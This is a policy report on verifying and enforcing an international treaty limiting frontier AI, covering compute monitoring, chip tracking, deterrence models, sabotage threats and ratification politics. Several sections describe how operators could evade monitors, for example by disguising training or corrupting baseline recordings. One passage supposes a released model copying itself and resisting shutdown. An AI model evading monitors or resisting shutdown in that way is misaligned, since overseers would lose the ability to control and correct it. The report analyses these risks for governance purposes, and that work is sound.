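The chips that train a model alternate about once a second between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program to find this pattern in the readings from a single meter on a data centre's power supply. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

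Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding training. The most effective concealed it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, this method also required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had no readings from a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

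In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested detection on real hardware, though only on one chip running a very small model. Kimpson recorded the chip's electric current during permitted work and built a monitor that flags anything different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods of forbidden training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

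One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips produced false alarms at the observed rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. They could dismiss most of these by responding only when many chips set off alarms at once, as a large training run should make them do. A worse problem is that the operator could corrupt the recording of permitted work that inspectors use for comparison. The monitor may then miss forbidden training and still appear to work normally.

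### Testing the model itself

Plan A's ceiling on capabilities would require inspectors to test models as well as count operations. They would first have to confirm that they were testing the model the other country uses. Some AI chips already have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved, which could confirm this without revealing the model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a state.

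Even tests of the right model might reveal little. *Position* (2026), a paper about safety testing, argues that no behavioural test, however well run, can establish that a model has no hidden objectives or that its most dangerous abilities stay within limits. It adds that methods for examining a model's inner workings aren't mature enough to establish this either.

### Following new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the industry depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If they couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today, partly because a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex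 to build in secret.

Chips could also help by reporting where they are. A server in a known place would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. The main weakness is that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think most chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

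The governments would still have to trust each other's registers. American inspectors would want to see the output of Chinese chip factories, and Chinese inspectors would want to know where American companies had sent their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the two countries would check each other's enforcement and any legal or commercial obstacles. Their confidence therefore applies only to the engineering.

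### Finding undeclared chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tried to map the world's AI chips from public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located the facilities that house 15% of the 20.2 million frontier chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

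A wider search could find more than the 15%, because Epoch looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would trace many of the remaining chips to their owners but might leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred hidden data centres with 10,000 chips each.

Cooling equipment is the main clue visible from above. The table shows how quickly it becomes less useful as sites shrink. The last column gives calculated times for chips running at full speed, but real training runs might take two or three times as long.

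| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Data centres of all kinds at least this large | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 4 months |

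The claim that satellites are reliable above about 10 megawatts rests on a single analysis, by Joshua Clymer. His program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better than a researcher with public images, but nobody had tried to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a government hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

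A site with 100 chips could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft within a year, but satellites reliably detect only sites at least a hundred times that size. Spies and whistleblowers would have to find the smaller sites.

Registering chips at the factory would also help. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before the treaty began. That is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. But Barnett warns that governments that expected a treaty might build up secret stocks beforehand. Smuggled chips also often leave no sales records.

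### What better algorithms do to the search

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10,000 chips today, about the fewest that satellites can reliably detect. At a factor of 3, the same job needs about 1,100 chips after two years and about 120 after four. At a factor of 60, it needs about 170 after one year and three after two.

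That range is enormous, and the gains may not carry over fully to small sites. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to evidence that how much several major innovations help depends on the scale of training. New hardware, however, makes small sites more capable, since each generation of chips fits more compute into the same building.

Finding hidden sites becomes the weak point because the other two tasks depend much less on size. Inspectors monitor declared chips individually, so a lower limit means more chips to watch and higher costs, but it doesn't make any one chip harder to watch. New chips still come from a few factories. If monitoring fails, governments can switch off the declared chips, or stop making new ones, and let inspectors confirm it. They have no such last resort for a site they can't find. A smaller site also needs fewer staff, so fewer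 people could reveal it.

### Checking a ban on research

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban like the one in the MIRI draft, but the basic difficulty is that research can require very little computing power. He cites Barnett's estimate that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

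Researchers need more than eight chips to test whether an idea works in a frontier model, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at exposing secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. At declared laboratories, AI could review the code and report only possible violations, so inspectors wouldn't need to read the rest. Inspectors could also check all training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still make a discovery,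 but using it to train a frontier model on a monitored cluster would risk exposure.

Even a ban that some researchers evade could slow progress. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a further assumption, then at 10% of the effort, efficiency that had been tripling each year would grow by about 12% a year, and the 10,000-chip job would still need about 8,000 chips after two years.

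The ban would be harder to check if AI systems did most of the research. A secret project would then need chips but very few people, which would make interviews and whistleblowers less useful. Scher is still unsure how easily countries could verify such a ban.

### When the model is finished

A finished model needs only a few chips to run, so Barnett thinks inspectors would have to monitor every cluster that could run a catastrophically dangerous model, including clusters far smaller than any in the table. If the model could do AI research, it might find more efficient algorithms while running on one of these small clusters.

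A developer would find it hard to prove that it had deleted a frontier model, partly because training creates many copies on different chips and the developer saves others along the way. Even if tamper-proof records covered the whole process, the developer might extract another copy from its own hardware, which would be easier for it than for an outside thief.

Release would be worse, especially if the model could copy itself to new computers and resist being shut down. A RAND report that Barnett cites considers extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Barnett thinks even these might fail. Monitoring therefore has to be continuous, as monthly visits would be of little use against a training run that takes 28 hours.

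### What else the inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections expose military secrets. In their model, a deal has two requirements: inspections must be likely enough to detect a violation that they deter cheating, and they must not reveal so much that the rival would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. Suppose deterrence requires a 70% chance of detection, but any inspections that achieve more than 60% would expose too much. No level of inspection would then meet both requirements, even if both governments would prefer a deal to an arms race.

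If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, states in the model could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because they could agree to inspections that caught every violation. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that arming is costly and inspections are free, but it suggests that better ways to protect secrets could be as valuable as better ways to detect cheating.

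Iraq is their clearest example. They argue that in the 1990s Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow it. By 1996 Iraq had no banned weapons left and had suspended its programmes. But the obstruction made Iraq look guilty, and the inspectors could never reassure the world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

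Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections conflict most with a state's security when a weapon closely resembles something civilian and when other secrets lie nearby. Both conditions apply to AI. Inspectors who rerun a training job may need the developer's code, data and model, and a stolen model is as useful as the original. A list of a country's data centres would also help a rival choose targets in a war. The conflict should be worse in closed states, so China might find inspections more threatening than the United States would, although American companies also guard their secrets closely.

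### Inspecting without seeing

Several groups are working on devices that would detect violations without revealing much else. If such a device raised the chance of detection from 60% to 75% with no further loss of secrecy, the deal in the example above would become possible.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every data cable into and out of a data centre. The taps would compute a hash of the traffic, a short digital fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data for a chosen moment, and a secure facility would check it without showing it to the auditor. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which matters because neither is likely to trust one made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could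 build a demonstration device in a few months.

Another idea, FlexHEG, would place a secure processor beside each AI chip to compare the chip's memory with the job the operator declared. Trying to open the enclosure would destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024 that one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years.

Governments could also limit what they share. An article in the security magazine War on the Rocks describes a joint office that would receive only narrow records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. It would ask for access to a site only if something looked wrong. The article adds that no verification system can give the two sides a shared interest in restraint if they don't already have one.

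Most of these ideas need years of research. Until then, Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often take the place of missing technology, but inspections expose the most secrets. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, yet they expect a determined state could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes real similarities between AI chips and nuclear material, but notes that nuclear inspections took decades to develop and still have significant gaps.

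Much of the detailed work comes from people who want governments to restrain AI, and they have reason to present a treaty as feasible and delay as dangerous. NIPP, at the other extreme, claims that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat" and gain an advantage. This judgement about China's motives doesn't show that inspections would fail. Scher and Thiergart already assume that well-resourced states will try to evade the rules. NIPP's suspicion matters most for hidden sites, since a government that planned to cheat from the start could set chips aside before it declared the rest.

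### Is the window closing?

Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each would be. He considers a government's refusal of inspections reversible, because the government can change its mind. He puts five in the worst category, "almost impossible" to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the creation of a dangerous model, and the release of such a model in either of two forms.

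He therefore recommends that governments start preparing before they decide whether to restrain AI. They could locate existing chips, limit the spread of chipmaking equipment and pay for research on monitoring. He would also steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres instead of owning them.

Barnett admits that nobody knows when the point of no return is, so his advice to act early would sound equally urgent whether that point was next year or in 2045. In the meantime, limits on chip sales would burden universities and small companies. A register of chips is easier to justify because it is fairly cheap and would be much harder to compile after the chips have scattered.

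If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, algorithmic progress at the lower estimate of 3-fold a year would cut that number to 10,000, the limit of reliable satellite detection, in about two years. At the higher estimate of 60-fold, it would take about seven months. Two years might be just enough time to develop FlexHEG, but not to install it worldwide.

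## Would cheating be deterred?

To sustain an agreement, inspectors need to catch only enough violations, soon enough, that a government expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated how much monitoring this would take during a pause in frontier AI and how that amount changes as the pause goes on. He wanted a test that any pause like the one in Plan A would have to pass.

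### Making cheating a bad bet

In the model, two countries have agreed to pause. One is six months ahead of the other, and either can secretly start advancing again. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless only one of them breaks the pause.

| Outcome | Payoff | Calculation |
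|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 2.5 | 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe × 3, minus a cost of 0.2 |
| Breakout: one advances and the rival doesn't answer | 3.2 | 80% × 5, minus 0.8 |
| Joint race: both advance | 1.0 | 60% × 3, minus 0.8 |
| Waiting: pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 | 80% × 1, minus 0.2 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. Monitoring helps if it exposes a breakout while the other country still has time to respond. That country then restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets a payoff of 1.0, as in a joint race, instead of 3.2.

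Suppose monitoring exposes a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the window lasts *w* months. The chance that nobody notices for the whole window is e^(−*mw*), so a cheat can expect 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*). Cheating is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the pause when

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so *m* has to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. That gives inspectors a 32% chance of exposing a breakout in time. In the model, this is enough to deter cheating because a successful cheat gains 0.7 over keeping the pause and an exposed one loses 1.5, which makes the expected gain from cheating about zero.

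This deters only a government that weighs the outcomes as Gan does. One that cheated anyway, because it valued victory more or misjudged the odds, would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

The countries wouldn't pay for that much monitoring. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a joint race, and Gan sets each country's monitoring bill at 27*m*. If *m* rises above 1.5/27, or about 0.056, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, and the countries would rather race. Even if they spent their whole gain on monitoring, they would have only a 49% chance of exposing a breakout in time.

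### Why time runs out

In the model, the response window is the time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. This window starts at 12 months, even though the follower is only six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and it has less left to copy.

During the pause nobody trains stronger models, but both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme begun in month 24 would have 16 times as much compute as one begun on the first day. He assumes research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research would go four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't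 changed.

A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating. The minimum required equals the most the countries will accept when the window is 6.9 months long, which happens in month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each country with a payoff of 0.7, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

| Change to the model | Cooperation can hold until month |
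|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

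Matched safety research helps deter cheating by making the pause itself safer. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the value of cooperation to 2.6, so the countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring helps more, protecting almost all of the 36-month pause in the model. By month 31.8, a country that started cheating would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

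Plan A's pause lasts five years, longer than any of these. In the model, a treaty that also froze the total stock of chips would keep the time the follower needs from shrinking, though governments would have to give up much of the growth they want from AI. An easier change is to require faster detection as the pause goes on. Inspectors who can expose a breakout within ten months are fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.6 months.

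The leader could also lengthen the window by slowing its rival. Gan finds that halving the spread of ideas to the follower adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. Secrecy would therefore lengthen the window more than a chip restriction of that kind, and Plan A's open research would shorten it.

### When cheating is dangerous for the cheat

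Whether cheating pays depends largely on how risky a lone breakout would be. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. If it were above 34%, cheating would not pay even without inspectors. At 35%, for example, a breakout would be worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from cooperation.

Inspections would still matter, because the game would have become a stag hunt. With a 35% risk, a country that paused while its rival advanced would get 0.45, compared with 1.0 if it had raced too. It should therefore pause only if it is at least 92% sure that its rival is pausing too. Few governments would be that sure without inspections.

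Greater fear of catastrophe can also weaken deterrence by making the threat to answer cheating with a race less believable. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses to calibrate his model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather wait than race in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but by month 10.4 the window has become too short, so the agreement would work for about four months.

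### What the model assumes

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and he chose the monitoring cost and the payoffs' risks of catastrophe as illustrations. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, and that restarting puts the leader back where it would have been in an open race. His calculation omits false alarms and the military secrets that inspections expose.

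He also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. Yet in his own simulation, a leader that waits out the whole 36 months while the follower overtakes it still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. His argument works only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack. So month 18.9 isn't a forecast, but the shrinking window is a more robust result, since it appeared in every variation he tried in which the countries had a window at all.

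Politically, the most important assumption is that the rival always responds to exposed cheating. If the rival were only 50% likely to respond, inspectors would need a 64% chance of exposing a breakout, well above the 49% that the countries could achieve at the start. With these payoffs, the agreement can't begin unless a response is at least 65% likely.

### Who would respond, and how

A response to cheating has to come while it can still make a difference, and the state that responds has to be willing to accept the harm to itself. The main options differ widely in how well they meet these conditions, and a threat that would deter a small country may not deter a nuclear power.

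| Response | Cost to the state that responds | Speed | Believable against a small state? | Believable against a nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | A new race | Weeks or months | Hardly, because it is out of proportion | Yes, if the responder fears its rival more than the technology |
| Sanctions | Lost trade | Months or years | Yes, if the great powers agree | Partly, but the target can retaliate |
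| Denying chips | Lost sales | Immediate for new chips, no effect on those already installed | Yes | Less so for China, which faces such controls already |
| Sabotage | Low in money, but it uses up secret methods | Days, after long preparation | Yes | Possibly, if it is covert |
| Military force | Deaths and a risk of war | Hours or days, if the site is known | Yes | Rarely |

The most believable threat the United States and China can make against each other is to resume development, because neither needs anyone's permission and each would want to do so if it saw the other overtaking it. But carrying out that threat would start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. This would be far out of proportion to a single training run at twice the legal limit. If the violator were a small country, a renewed race between two superpowers could easily do more harm than the violation.

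Sanctions can be proportionate, but they are slow. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and Iran accepted detailed limits on its nuclear programme three years later. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has kept building nuclear weapons. With 12 months or less to respond to cheating, states have to use sanctions mainly as a threat to deter it.

Trade restrictions are also expensive to use against a large economy. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronics and weapons, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Each country could hurt the other badly, which gives both some power to deter cheating, but both backed off within three weeks.

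Cutting off chips would quickly limit a small country's plans, since it couldn't make its own chips, but it wouldn't stop a hidden project that already had its hardware. The United States also can't threaten China with chip controls it has already imposed. Washington could threaten to restore those controls only if it relaxed them while China kept the agreement. Chips that need regular approval to keep running would let the punishment take effect much faster, if both governments accepted them.

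### The Security Council and the clause on force

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea even though the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against a state that leaves an AI treaty.

The veto makes the Security Council nearly useless against a permanent member. In 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Permanent members can also use the veto to protect other countries. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended the panel's work.

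The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement for smaller countries, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept it for themselves. Thirty days would fit inside even the 5.7-month window at month 24 of Gan's pause, although the sanctions would still need time to have an effect.

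If all this fails, the MIRI draft treaty lets a member take "Protective Actions" when credible evidence shows that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. The member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or destroy data centres. It may do this to other members, countries that never joined and countries that have left. Whether attacking a country that never accepted the treaty is legitimate is a separate question.

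Scher and colleagues limit the clause. Except in an emergency, a state must try milder measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its target and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the threat as an excuse to annex land or overthrow a government. They think the deterrent works better if everyone can read it in advance, and that written limits may prevent some abuse.

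The limits depend on promises that would be hard to keep. Members agree not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but a government whose data centres had just been bombed would have little reason to keep that promise. The Executive Council reviews each action afterward, but the United States and China could each block a finding that its own attack lacked good cause.

Leaders might also refuse to use force against a violator. Barnett admits this but argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible for the leaders who sign the treaty but less so for their successors. If the violator had nuclear weapons, leaders would also have to fear its AI project more than nuclear war.

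### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Iraq and Iran provide the best evidence of what force can do to a secret or disputed weapons programme. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. Saddam Hussein then put much more effort into a hidden programme to enrich uranium. When the United States went to war with Iraq ten years later, its initial target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

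After the war, inspectors did more to dismantle Iraq's weapons programme than the bombing had. Iraq later obstructed them, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days to reduce its ability to make banned weapons, though Iraq had none left by then. The inspectors had left just before the attack and didn't return for almost four years, so the strikes deprived the outside world of its best source of information.

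Iran's nuclear programme survived both sabotage and bombing. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, partly to disable the underground plant at Fordow.

Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the sites. An early US intelligence assessment estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards put the delay at up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in November 2025 the agency's inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

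These attacks delayed the programmes but made them harder to inspect. A similar delay could be valuable in AI. If rivals destroyed a cluster of 100,000 chips before a training run finished, the owner might need a year or more to replace it, and new chips would be easy to monitor. But the attackers would have to find the cluster and strike it before the run ended. A finished AI model would be far easier to hide than the heavy containers of uranium that Iran had to move to protect its stockpile.

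Threatening force is much harder against a nuclear power, or even a country that could do great damage without nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. They sounded out Moscow but held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor, but a war would have exposed Seoul to fire from thousands of artillery pieces.

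Having nuclear weapons doesn't protect a state from every attack. In 2025 Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and India struck Pakistani air bases. Neither attack led to nuclear war, but neither was meant to take away something the victim thought would decide its future. An attack on a project to build superintelligence might be, so a government considering one could draw little reassurance from these cases.

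### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could prevent an AI race without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

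Rivals would first spy on a project and then sabotage it covertly. If that failed, they could move to open cyberattacks, for instance on its power supply, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to each other in advance. They also want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

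MAIM requires very little trust, and it has an advantage over the threat to resume development because a state could stop a breakout without joining the race. But it requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, based on evidence about work inside a laboratory, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's supporters admit. A state that misread the evidence might attack an ordinary project or miss a dangerous one.

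MIRI's *Refining MAIM* raises the related objection that nobody has drawn a clear line that a project must not cross, and doubts that sabotage could deny a rival its progress. Stuxnet supports that doubt. The stakes and uncertainty are also so great that a government's calculations could change suddenly. MIRI still agrees with the premise that states can't be expected to do nothing while a rival develops AI without limits.

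*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also points out that a threat of sabotage slows development peacefully only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. One leader who hasn't understood the threat, or thinks it is a bluff, could set off the escalation it was meant to prevent. The paper also predicts that such deterrence will be temporary because chips and algorithms will improve. It acknowledges that an unrestricted race raises the risk of escalation too, so this objection doesn't show that racing would be safer.

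Critics and supporters also disagree about who would be the aggressor. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary on the proposal by three RAND researchers (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in AI Frontiers, replies that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. This would be convincing if governments could tell a bid for dominance from an attempt to avoid falling behind, but the American laboratories that Bessent sees as a defence could look to Beijing like a bid for dominance.

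A treaty would fix some of these faults. It would give states a training threshold to enforce and inspectors to watch for violations, so a threat of sabotage would be clearer and less likely to rest on a mistake. States could then respond to violations with sabotage, which would be faster than sanctions and less destructive than a new race. A treaty and the threat of sabotage seem to work better together than alone, but neither can stop a project that nobody has found.

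### Showing that a lead is safe

A threat to punish cheating works only if a state that keeps the rules expects to be safe. A country that is behind may cheat, or attack, because it fears what the leading country will do with its advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They argue that this policy, which they call restraint, is in America's own interest, because a war started by a frightened rival would be terrible even for the winner. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

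The simplest signal is a public promise, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. That may be enough for most purposes. But an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had overwhelming power, when it might value domination more than its reputation. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. American voters also might not punish their government for breaking its promise if the country seemed to benefit.

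Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A rival might trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how such power would change anyone who held it. Presidents' past behaviour is weak evidence of this effect, because no president has had that much power.

They therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. The measures they discuss include rules of behavior that require a model to respect other countries' sovereignty, hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changes to war powers. As with treaty-following agents, a rival would have to check for unrestricted copies. The assurances would probably also have to cover private companies. After AlphaGo, a program built by a Google-owned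 laboratory, beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

Patell and Guest doubt that these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and would want to use it. Real governments will be less certain, and so easier to reassure. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give any country such power, a 50% chance that the United States will gain it first, and a 40% chance that it would then try to destroy their state. The combined risk is 10%. Signals that halved the last figure would cut the combined risk to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance might also need to last only until China caught up.

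Reassurance could make an agreement easier to keep, because control matters less to a country that expects to be safe without it. If control were worth 3 instead of 4 in Gan's model, the chance of exposing a breakout in time needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to 21%. But at 2.5, a country would rather wait (a payoff of 0.6) than respond to a breakout by racing (0.55), and it would still do slightly better by cheating than by cooperating. Cheating loses its advantage only when control is worth 2 or less. Partial reassurance could therefore weaken the threat of a new race before it removed the reason to cheat, and the countries would then need another deterrent, such as sanctions or sabotage.

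## Can governments keep such a promise at home, and do their citizens want it?

A president can believe in a treaty and still fail to deliver it. Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* describes international bargaining as a two-level game. Governments negotiate with each other and with the legislators, officials, companies and voters whose support they need at home. A country's win-set is Putnam's term for the deals these domestic groups would accept. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

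Suppose the US Senate would approve an AI treaty only if it allowed at least 15 short-notice inspections a year in China, and China's leaders would accept no more than 20. The governments could settle on any number from 15 to 20. If the Senate insisted on 25, the governments could not agree. But a demanding Senate can help American negotiators. If its minimum were 19, they could truthfully say that the Senate would reject 15.

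Putnam distinguishes a government that breaks a promise because it gains by cheating from one that can't win domestic approval for it. Inspections and penalties do little about the second problem, and a rival may struggle to tell the two apart, since a government that wants to cheat can blame its legislature.

### Hard to join, easy to leave

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. The 17 least populous states, home to about 7% of Americans, elect 34 senators. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, and the United States has never ratified it. New START got 71 votes in 2010, four more than the 67 it would have needed with all 100 senators present.

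An AI treaty would probably also need a domestic law, because it would mostly restrict companies. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law applying it to American industry. That law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor can drop it just as easily. Barack Obama accepted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran on his own authority. Trump abandoned it in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found in 2019 that American agreements made as treaties tended to last longer than executive agreements, though that may be because presidents send the Senate the agreements they most want to last. A middle route is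 for both houses to approve an agreement by simple majority, as they did in 1972 with the first limits on American and Soviet missiles.

A later president could withdraw the United States from even a ratified treaty. The Constitution doesn't say who may end a treaty, and presidents have done so without a Senate vote. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, and Trump left the INF Treaty this way in 2019. Plan A's limits would run from 2029 to 2040, through the elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 20% chance of producing a president who would withdraw, there would be a 36% chance that the agreement wouldn't survive both, and China would have good reason to prepare for that.

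A president has more freedom to act without policymakers' support when he promises very little. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Trump agreed to a dialogue anyway.

### Are democracies more reliable?

Fearon argued in 1994 that democracies can make more believable threats because voters punish leaders who back down in public. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost, and many have extended the argument to promises. In an experiment that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out of the crisis. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to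 break their alliances in wartime. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel later found that non-democracies broke alliances more often after a leader with a different base of support took over, while democracies did not.

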